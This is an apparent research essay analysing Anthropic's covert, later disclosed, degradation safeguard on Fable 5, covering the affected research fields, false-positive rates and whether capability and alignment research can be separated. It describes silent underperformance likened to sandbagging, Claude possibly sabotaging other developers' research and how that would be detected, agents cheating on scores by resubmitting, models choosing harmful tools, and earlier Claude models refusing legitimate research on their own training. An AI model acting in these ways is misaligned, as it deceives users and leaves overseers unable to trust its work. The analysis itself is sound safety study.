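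*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the safeguard plausibly ran against the constitution. The user receives a lower-quality answer that appears to be the model's best, which is what the constitution is meant to prevent. A literal-minded defender could answer that the constitution is about Claude's own choices and that Claude deceived nobody, since a model under a steering vector may produce the best answer it can with its remaining abilities and may have no information that anything has changed. But a promise about the model is of little use to people if it doesn't cover the rest of the system that produces the answers.

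Forethought is more concerned about what else a company could do with the same method. Changes made while a model is answering requests are easier to hide than changes to its training, and a company can switch them on and off quickly. They could target one political party or even one person, and a government could press a company to make them. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to make such changes without disclosing them, so that an employee who discovers one has a clear reason to report it. It also wants companies to publish "system specs" describing the behaviour of the whole product as well as the model. Forethought does not suggest that Anthropic did any of these worse things, and Anthropic had at least disclosed the safeguard, although on a page that few people would read.

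Lambert was harsher, writing in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". This is wrong in the usual technical sense, because a misaligned model pursues something its developer didn't intend, and Fable 5 was doing what Anthropic intended. But he noticed a real resemblance to something researchers worry about, a model that seems to cooperate while secretly holding back. It makes little difference to the user whether the model or the company decided to hold back.

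Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance to prevent sexual or violent material. He thought critics were treating a difference of degree as a difference of kind. He has a point, since every model reflects its developer's choices. However, a restriction from training usually applies to everyone and often shows up as a refusal. The Fable 5 safeguard made the model worse at a professional task for selected requests, while the model appeared to work normally. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions of that kind.

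"Silent degradation" is a more accurate description than "secret sabotage", the term some critics used. As a reply on X pointed out, giving a less useful answer is different from sabotaging a user's systems. Nothing in the card suggests that Fable 5 would delete files, plant faults or break working code, and Anthropic wrote that it expected minimal effects apart from reduced effectiveness in developing frontier models.

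The distinction is harder to draw when the model works as an agent, writing code and running it over many hours, because its answer becomes part of the user's system. If Fable 5 used an inefficient way to feed data to the chips, the training run would still work, but it might take a month instead of three weeks. The user would pay for the extra week and never learn why. The user might not care much that this isn't sabotage in the sense of an attack.

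### Effects on the model

Anthropic assesses what it calls model welfare, in case its models have experiences that matter morally, and section 7.6 of the card covers how the hidden safeguard affected the model. Anthropic reported that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, accompanied by apparent distress. It compared this to "answer thrashing", a pattern from an earlier model's card in which the model is heading for one answer, writes another and keeps trying to correct it without success. This suggests that the prototypes interfered with the model's internal calculations and did more than reword prompts, though Anthropic doesn't specify the method.

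The company then tracked distress through outward signs in the model's text and through probes that look for distress-like patterns in its activations. By these measures, the version it launched caused no more apparent distress than running the model without the safeguard. It is not known whether the patterns correspond to any feeling. The reasoning failures also show that it is hard to make a model slightly worse at one thing without disrupting it more generally. Anthropic's expectation of minimal side effects depended on having solved this problem.

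Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and then interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic did not list the central ones but wrote that it had resolved them by launch. Mythos 5 said it preferred the later design, which openly passes requests to a weaker model, though it had some concerns about that too. These preferences are weak evidence about welfare. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states instead of taking them at face value.

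Section 2.4.3.1 of the card discusses the risk that Claude's own misaligned behaviour, rather than a safeguard, might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers that use it. Anthropic thought this risk was limited, partly because its terms forbid those developers to use Claude for such work and partly because the new safeguard gave them less reason to try.

According to the changelog of 11 June, Anthropic removed a footnote from this section about "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards" because it was no longer relevant. It also deleted the word "further" to make clear that the safeguard no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's others. The changelog doesn't reproduce the footnote, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had admitted a problem or argued there wasn't one. But the company had evidently recognised that hiding a safeguard raised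 a question about the model's alignment.

Mowshowitz noticed a tension between this section and the new restrictions, and Anthropic's view of how sabotage would be detected adds to it. Anthropic expected that if Claude started to undermine another developer's research, the developer would probably notice, either from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable actions". It rated this as only a weak protection, and the hidden safeguard would have weakened it further, because a developer who saw Claude do inexplicably poor work on a training pipeline could have attributed it to the safeguard rather than to sabotage.

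## Which research was blocked, and which was only at risk?

The contract and the safeguard cover different work, although Anthropic presented the safeguard as a way of enforcing the contract. A student who builds a small general-purpose chatbot with Claude's help and publishes it breaches the terms as Anthropic explains them. But the chatbot is far less capable than frontier models, so a safeguard that worked as intended wouldn't affect the student. Anthropic named AI chip design as a target of the safeguard, but the competing-use clause arguably doesn't cover it, because a chip is not an AI model and Anthropic doesn't sell chips. Many other researchers do work that neither the contract nor the safeguard is meant to cover, and they lose Fable 5's help only when a classifier makes a mistake.

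"Blocked" is also too strong a word for most of what happened. The hidden version refused no requests. According to Anthropic's revised system card, the visible version blocks flagged requests by default only on the API, where developers can turn on fallback instead. A researcher whose request is flagged in the app therefore gets an answer from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, while an automated experiment that calls the API may stop.

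### What Anthropic meant to restrict

Anthropic gives three examples of frontier LLM development but doesn't define it or set a threshold, such as a number of chips or an amount of computation. Academics and open-model groups also do all three, usually on a much smaller scale.

The first is building pretraining pipelines. In pretraining, a model learns language and facts by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The pipeline is the software that removes duplicates and junk from this text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), mixes the sources in chosen proportions and keeps the chips supplied with data. A frontier company processes trillions of tokens this way, while a university group might process ten billion to test whether a new way of filtering web pages produces a better small model. Groups that release fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for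 AI with its Olmo series, work on a larger scale than university groups and publish their pipelines too.

Distributed training infrastructure is the software that lets many chips train one model. Even small models can need it. With a common training method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory, because the chip also stores the latest correction and some running averages. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, but a widely used data-centre chip has only 80. Engineers split the model between chips, or give each chip different examples and average the corrections after every step. A frontier company does this across many thousands of chips, while a doctoral student may use the eight in one server.

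The third example is the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. An academic group might design a new circuit for multiplying tables of numbers, simulate it and perhaps have a small test chip made. Open-model groups rarely design chips, but they write kernels, short programs that control how a chip carries out one operation, and these may also fall within the target. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the US and its allies had an advantage in chips and the software that runs them. The safeguards were meant to keep Claude from eroding that advantage, for example by optimising adversaries' chips. It is unclear whether the target includes kernels for ordinary Nvidia cards.

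Distillation is not part of this category, although The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation.

Anthropic's intended target differs from ordinary research mostly in scale, and requests often don't show it. Kotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that code for loading data or coordinating chips carries no "scale tag" for a classifier to read, because the same patterns appear in a frontier system and in a small model for someone's own product. This is slightly overstated, because a request that mentions 20,000 chips reveals a lot, and when Claude works as a coding agent, the surrounding files may show how big the project is. But forty lines of pasted code and an error message reveal very little, and someone who wants to hide a large project can leave out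 the numbers.

Anthropic said the classifiers are narrow, but a few paragraphs later in the card it wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision after the launch. Coverage is the share of targeted requests that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The target may well be narrow, but putting coverage first means accepting that the classifiers will also flag work close to it.

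### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a model into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which is Brown's field. Suppose a researcher has an open-weight model try each of 500 mathematics problems eight times, scores the answers, and trains the model to favor those that scored above the average for that problem. After 200 steps the scores stop rising, so the researcher pastes the training code into Fable 5 and asks why.

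In such a system, some chips produce answers while others update the parameters, and the software keeps copying the new parameters from one group to the other. A classifier could easily flag this because it is distributed training infrastructure, and companies improve frontier models in much the same way. But neither post-training nor reinforcement learning is among Anthropic's examples, and the model being trained may be tiny.

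Researchers in this field said more about their expectations than about flagged requests. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wrote after the reversal that he could now easily test Fable in his own work and know whether it was restricted. He expected extra false positives at first but listed none of his own. A reader commented on his post that Fable's safeguards had flagged a question about why there hadn't been more work like a little-known 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into smaller ones. The paper is years older than today's large language models and the reader wasn't asking for code, so this can hardly have been frontier development.

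### Safety-focused pretraining

Some safety researchers try to make a model safer by changing its pretraining data. They might remove documents about dangerous viruses, then check whether the model does poorly on questions about the subject and still does well on everything else. To do this properly, they need to train two models, one on the filtered text and one on the full text. A typical request would be for a program that filters 100 billion tokens and trains both models on the same number of chips.

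This field is the hardest to tell apart from the work Anthropic is targeting, because the researcher is building a pretraining pipeline. The only differences are the size of the models and the reason for training them, and a competitor could also claim to be doing safety research.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted the day after the release, names safety-focused pretraining, post-training and interpretability as work close to the boundary. Its author had asked many friends in safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard, which made them very hesitant to use Fable 5. This is evidence that the safeguard discouraged people from using the model, which is a real harm, but not that it weakened any answers they received. No report of a visible flag on safety-focused pretraining has turned up.

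### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. For example, a researcher might ask Fable 5 to write code that records the activations in one layer of an open-weight model over 10,000 prompts and then trains a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each long list of activations as a combination of a few recognisable features, such as "this text is in French" or "this code contains an error".

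The request has nothing to do with building a more capable model, so it is further from Anthropic's examples than the other fields are, but its vocabulary is very similar. The code loads a large language model, handles layers and optimizers, and trains a network. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it also has to use several chips, because the parameters alone take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A classifier would make many mistakes here if it relied heavily on such words, but might make very few if it had learned what the code was for. Anthropic has not published a test that shows which is closer to the truth.

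The essay cites Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as someone reluctant to use Fable 5 because of the hidden safeguard. This too was a worry about what might happen, and the essay does not report that any of his requests were flagged.

### Outside evaluation

Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Much of the software they need is ordinary programming, which a classifier has little reason to flag. Problems arise when they test how good Fable 5 is at AI research, because the test questions are themselves requests for AI development. An evaluator might give the model a training program and ask it to make the program reach the same accuracy in half the time. Even a perfect classifier should flag the most realistic of these tests, so better precision wouldn't solve the evaluator's problem.

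According to the system card, Anthropic has outside testers of its choosing examine different iterations of a model before release, and the research organisation METR tested this one's ability to do AI research. This is only a partial solution, because academics whom Anthropic hasn't invited have only the public version. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics immediately feared the restrictions would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

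Scientists who build AI models for their own subjects have a related problem, because two classifiers might flag the same request. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the policy by joking that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. He did not describe a test. Another of Lambert's readers, who works on language models trained on genomes, wouldn't try to talk to Fable. Anthropic evidently doesn't regard all such work as frontier development. In its release announcement, it said that Mythos 5 had designed and trained a machine-learning model to match up cells with the same role in different species.

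### Why 0.03% could be a lot

The first version affected 0.03% of traffic, which Anthropic expected to be "concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Most people who use Claude never train a language model. They write emails, build websites or ask about their health, and they make so many requests that any specialist's share of the total looks tiny.

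The two percentages allow a rough estimate of how heavily the safeguard could affect the organisations concerned. If all the affected requests, 0.03% of traffic, came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude about as much as the average, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they were very heavy users and produced 1% of all traffic, it would affect 3%. Anthropic hasn't published these organisations' share of traffic. Either figure would be consistent with its assurance that most AI research is unaffected.

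The estimate also doesn't show how many flags were mistakes. Kotlikov makes this point and adds that Anthropic had an interest in a low estimate. In an example with invented inputs, the safeguard flags 300 of one million requests, or 0.03%. Suppose 100 of the million are real frontier development and the classifier catches 90 of them. The other 210 flags, or 70% of the total, are then false positives.

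Such a classifier would still be very good by the usual standards, catching 90% of the requests it was meant to catch and wrongly flagging only about one in 4,800 harmless ones. Most of its flags would still be wrong, because harmless requests outnumber the targeted ones by almost 10,000 to one. Anthropic's statement that hidden safeguards allowed "very few false positives" could therefore be true as a share of traffic even if most of the people affected had done nothing Anthropic wanted to stop.

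The result depends on the assumed number of real cases. If there were 300 in the million and the classifier caught 270, only 30 flags, or 10%, would be mistakes. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and Anthropic can only estimate.

Later reports put the figure for the visible version at 0.05% of traffic. Neither section 1.5 of Anthropic's revised card nor the company's statement on X about the change gives a traffic estimate, so the figure is unconfirmed. It is consistent with Anthropic's warning that visibility would bring more false positives. At that rate, a million requests would produce 500 flags, and with the same 100 real cases, at least 400 of those flags, or 80%, would be wrong.

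Neither percentage is comparable with the figure of fewer than 5% that Anthropic gave for its other three classifiers, because that figure counted sessions. A session with one flag in a hundred requests counts as affected.

### What users reported once they could see the flags

The question about the 2012 paper is one of very few specific reports. Another user said they were switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking and trying to correct possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. They said Opus 4.8's work was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message, so the loss looks small in that case.

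Both users posted after Anthropic had announced the visible version, but neither said which classifier was responsible. It might have been the AI development classifier, or the biology or cybersecurity classifier making a stranger mistake. Such mistakes were common that week. The Understanding AI article reports that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

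These are anecdotes and probably give a distorted picture. People post about flags that look absurd, but rarely about the hundreds of research questions that Fable 5 answered normally, and anyone the safeguard correctly stopped has good reason to keep quiet. There was also little time to collect reports, because Anthropic announced the visible version on June 11 and suspended the model on June 12.

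The closest to systematic evidence is the benchmark testing covered in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch and found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the model refused about 35% of the tasks, and the safeguards labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Vals AI found that it refused almost every cybersecurity and biology question. These results show that the classifiers were very broad in some subjects, but none of the testers reported a separate rate for AI research.

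An outside group could now measure that rate fairly easily. It could write a few hundred requests from the borderline fields, have researchers agree on which ones Anthropic's description covers, and send them all to the API, which returns the category of each refusal. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

In August, Anthropic said that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. In a passage about cybersecurity in the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It has given no comparable figure for AI development.

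## Can capability research be separated from alignment research?

Will Brown's phrase "capability and alignment research are coupled" can mean at least three things. One is that the same methods make models both more capable and better behaved. Another is that both kinds of researcher rely on the same software, skills and open-weight models. A third is that alignment researchers need the strongest available models as assistants. All three are plausible, but each needs different evidence.

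If the fields share methods, techniques from one should improve results in the other, or safety scores should rise whenever capability does. If they share tools and models, some alignment experiments should be impossible without the products of capability research. Testing the claim about assistants requires a controlled comparison in which researchers work on the same alignment problem with either a stronger or a weaker model.

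### How an alignment method became a product

The standard example of a shared method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced it in 2017 as alignment work. They wanted to teach a system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, and showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from people's choices between short video clips.

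In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3, its language model, better at following instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts that InstructGPT initially did worse on some public language tests, a loss known as the "alignment tax", which OpenAI greatly reduced by mixing some pretraining back in. In other experiments, models below about 10 billion parameters also did worse after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests given without worked examples. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, and RLHF soon became a normal step in building a chatbot.

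RLHF began as alignment work, but it made models much more useful and helped create the market in which Anthropic now competes. This is good evidence that alignment and capability research share methods, but RLHF is only one technique, and probably an unusually easy one to sell, because it trains a model towards whatever people prefer, and people prefer competent answers. Some narrower alignment problems also have commercial value. A reward-hacking model scores well without doing what the user wants, for example by rigging the tests its code has to pass. A programming assistant that stops doing this is safer and a better product.

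### Do safety tests measure safety or capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how far this overlap extends by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks. The researchers used 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

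They then reduced the twelve scores to one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. If *B* is the table of standardised scores and *PC*₁ the list of weights, model *i* has the capability score (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, 0% if there is no relation and −100% if the order is reversed. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level is hardly distinct from a capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The chat models gave these results, with every benchmark scored so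 that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
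| GCG | Resists jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

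The results are mixed for Brown's claim. More capable models know more about ethics and repeat fewer misconceptions, so on these measures capability research achieves some of the aims of alignment research. But the more capable models were also more sycophantic and no better at resisting jailbreaks. Those problems need separate work, and Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should concentrate on problems of this kind, which will persist as models grow.

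Correlations across finished models are also only indirect evidence about research. The companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, which could raise some of the correlations. A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still isolate a safety improvement if a researcher tests the same model before and after a change. Ren and colleagues accept this but expect people to abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They also left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks, so the study omitted some of the research with the best claim to be separate from capability.

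### What later studies found

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the finding that the relation between capability and safety depends on the kind of safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into one score and compared it with how models behaved. Across 21 models, the score had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the estimates were so uncertain that the true relation might not have changed. Models with similar knowledge scores often differed in safety depending on their developer.

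*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tried to measure a model's inclination to choose harmful tools separately from its skill. The model was given a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while the pressure increased, for instance through a deadline. Since both tools do the same job, choosing the harmful one reflects the model's inclination more than its ability. The study found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from this inclination. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when their names sounded harmful and 59.3% when the names sounded innocent.

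Size doesn't predict safety reliably either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no general relation between size and resistance to attacks across a range of models. Larger versions of Google's Gemma resisted attacks better, but larger Llama and Qwen models resisted them less well. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety gains levelled off at about 4 billion parameters and that a developer's choices in post-training mattered more than scale. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 lower for avoiding harm.

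*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) shows how safetywashing can arise unintentionally. Across 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that a robot could carry out ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the researchers' measure of safety awareness ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. Larger models produced safe plans more often mainly because more of their plans worked.

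Canale proposes measuring each risk separately, and models the effort needed to keep one kind of failure below a fixed level as *B*(*N*) = *aN*^*α*, where *N* is the model's capability, often approximated by its size. A model ten times larger needs ten times the effort if *α* is 1, but only about three times as much if *α* is 0.5, in which case alignment becomes a smaller part of the total work.

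Using public data on small text classifiers, Canale estimated that the computation needed to resist attacks grows with model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. In a pilot on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was close to zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. The estimate for sycophancy, 0.89, was too uncertain to classify. These are small experiments by one researcher, who makes no claim about frontier models, but they are a reason to doubt any general statement that alignment gets easier or harder as capability grows.

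### The case for shared tools and open models

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two universities published an experiment that bears on the other two meanings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research on ten failures that people can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

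Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate system then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model's resistance to jailbreaks from 60% to 80% scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them does, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another.

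They rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not clearly change their results.

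The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison isn't direct, and that researchers at frontier companies might have done better with more time and resources. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, though none of the methods they reported came from cheating.

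The experiment is strong evidence that alignment research uses the products of capability research. The agents worked only on models that others had pretrained and released, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's Olmo. They had to change the models' parameters, which outsiders can't do with a closed model like Claude. They also used ordinary post-training methods. For power seeking, 95% of their proposals used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and is common in commercial work. Someone could presumably use the system that ran the agents to seek higher scores in mathematics just as readily by changing the benchmarks.

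Still, the small models already existed, and restricting Claude could not remove them. A block on building new models would damage this kind of research only if alignment researchers also needed newer or larger open models. They often do, because some failures appear only in more capable systems, but the experiments on small models show that much useful work can be done without them.

### Do alignment researchers need the strongest models?

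Chen and colleagues show that a capable assistant can be very productive in alignment research at low cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. But their main results don't compare stronger and weaker assistants on the same task, so they don't show that the strongest model is necessary. The assistant was Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model, so a researcher who lost access to Fable 5 for a particular question could still use the model that produced these results.

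In another test, a weaker model improved a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model reached 65% on a combined measure of the ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72%. Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8 were close in capability, so the test provides little evidence about much weaker assistants, but it is evidence against the idea that only the best model can do this work.

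The claim may be more accurate for harder research. All ten failures had benchmarks that an agent could use to check its progress. Many important questions lack such benchmarks, including how to find out what a model believes when it has reason to hide it. The scores are also proxies for behaviour in real use, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They worry that alignment research by AI may advance more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

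A stronger assistant could help with those questions, but it could also make mistakes that are harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing safety case with critical errors, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Developers would then trust a misaligned model. On this view, access to the strongest model is only useful if people can check its work, and better methods of checking may help more than a better assistant.

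### The case for separation

People who think the fields can be separated can accept that they overlap and still argue for differential development, which means favouring work that improves safety more than it improves capability. Ren and colleagues define differential safety progress this way and point to methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. The results from Chen and colleagues also fit this argument, since the agents reduced specific failures while general capability stayed roughly the same.

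Auditing is perhaps the clearest case of alignment research that can be separated from capability research. An auditor might put a model through hundreds of simulated conversations and record when it lies or misuses a tool. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't make the model more capable. The auditor needs a model to audit, and the findings can help a developer build a better product later, but the audit itself does little to speed up development of the next model. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses is another example, because success means making the model less capable in one respect.

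Anthropic relies on such a separation when it says that its classifiers have a narrow target and leave most AI research unaffected. Its best published evidence about alignment research is in section 6.3.4 of the system card, which reports a test of whether its models refuse single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety application. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic had tested, and Fable 5 refused slightly more often than that but less often than all the older models.

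This is an improvement on earlier Claude models. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested some of them as research assistants in a simulated AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. Those refusals came from the models' own training, not from a classifier for frontier development. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, have the same parameters, so the small gap between them probably comes from Fable 5's additional safeguards or from chance.

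But the test can't show whether the frontier-development safeguard left alignment research unaffected. It counted refusals, so a silently weakened model could have scored perfectly while giving poor help. The requests also made their safety purpose clear, which a pasted error message from a training run usually doesn't. Each request was a single exchange, but much research is now done in long sessions in which the model writes and runs code. The visible version of the safeguard blocks flagged API requests by default, so the refusal rate might have changed. The changelog of 11 June lists no change to this section.

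### What follows if the two are coupled

Critics of the safeguard argue that if capability and alignment research are coupled, blocking one must hamper the other. But if the link runs both ways, helping alignment researchers also advances capability. That would give Anthropic a reason to restrict more, because its stated concern is about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems".

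Whether the link runs both ways depends on what "coupled" means. When the two fields share a method, such as RLHF, progress in one readily becomes progress in the other. Shared tools connect them more loosely, because an auditor can use a training library or an open model without improving it. If alignment researchers simply need strong assistants, the link may run only one way. Giving them Fable 5 would help them audit models or search for hidden flaws, but would not necessarily help anyone build a more capable system.

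Because Brown builds open-weight models, his strongest argument is that alignment researchers depend on what people like him produce. The argument about strong assistants would help him less, because Anthropic could accept it, give safety researchers unrestricted access to Fable 5 and still refuse to help Prime Intellect train a model.

The critics' argument requires more than a coupling between capability and alignment research. It also requires that the blocked requests include a substantial part of what alignment researchers ask for, and that the alternatives, such as Opus 4.8 or another company's model, are considerably worse. Finally, the lost alignment research must be worth more than any safety gained from slower capability research.

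Anthropic's position also depends on unproven assumptions. It assumes that Fable 5 would noticeably speed up other developers and that they would be less careful, though it admits it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It also assumes that its safeguards hinder alignment research only slightly, which is why it stresses how narrow the classifiers are. That second assumption is hard to reconcile with a belief that alignment and capability research are strongly coupled. If nearly all useful alignment work also advanced capability, a narrow safeguard would leave most of the acceleration untouched, and a broad one would block the safety research that Anthropic says it wants to spare.

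Both sides' arguments also depend on Fable 5 being a very good research assistant. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. It also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller speedup could still matter, especially to a team with few engineers. But if the speedup was slight, the safeguard did little to hinder either alignment research or competitors.

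The classifier would be hard to build even for someone who knew exactly how closely the fields are linked. Suppose two teams ask Fable 5 to make the same preference-optimisation code run faster on 64 chips. One wants to train a model to seek less power, and the other wants to make a rival chatbot more popular. If the fields are strongly coupled, the faster code serves both aims no matter which team gets it, and no classifier can allow one and prevent the other. If the fields are separate, the teams differ in their training data and in what they do with the finished model, and neither has to appear in the request.

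Anthropic could instead look at who is asking. It announced a trusted access programme for biology that gives vetted users with beneficial projects the relevant abilities of Mythos 5. It describes no such programme for alignment researchers in the part of the card that introduces the new safeguards. Vetting would let Anthropic take purpose into account, but students and independent researchers would probably find it harder to qualify than people at established laboratories.

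## Did restricting other developers make AI safer?

Anthropic defended the frontier-development safeguard as a way to reduce risk. Its reasoning comes from section 6.1 of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, four months before Fable 5. A developer can make its own model hard to misuse and still add to the danger, because a strong model helps other companies build strong models. Those models may pose similar risks and have weaker protections.

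Anthropic listed several ways this could happen. Other developers might distil its models, obtain its trade secrets, or study a finished model to work out how Anthropic had improved it. A successful model also draws investment into the whole industry, and when Anthropic reserves a lot of computing power, suppliers build more. The list doesn't include rivals using Claude as a research assistant, which is what the safeguard targets. The first version of the system card did cover this, citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", as quoted in Interconnects, but the revised section omits that phrase.

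Contract terms alone do little about the problem because they mostly restrain developers who are willing to follow them. A university group that reads the terms may stop using Claude to build its model, while a reckless company ignores them and gains an advantage. Anthropic wrote in the card that using classifiers "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a good argument for enforcement if the classifier catches the reckless company at least as often as the university group. But it may catch the company less often, since a company with experienced engineers is better at disguising its requests.

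Anthropic was less sure that slowing others down makes the world safer. In the Risk Report it wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, and a footnote gives reasons on both sides. Faster progress leaves less time to improve safeguards, pass laws, and study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. But it may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It may also mean that very advanced AI arrives while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely to produce dangerous goals, and before hardware becomes so plentiful that progress speeds up even more.

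The point about democracies is a reason to slow Chinese developers, but hardly a reason to slow an American start-up like Prime Intellect, which the safeguard also applied to.

### How much could Fable 5 speed up a rival?

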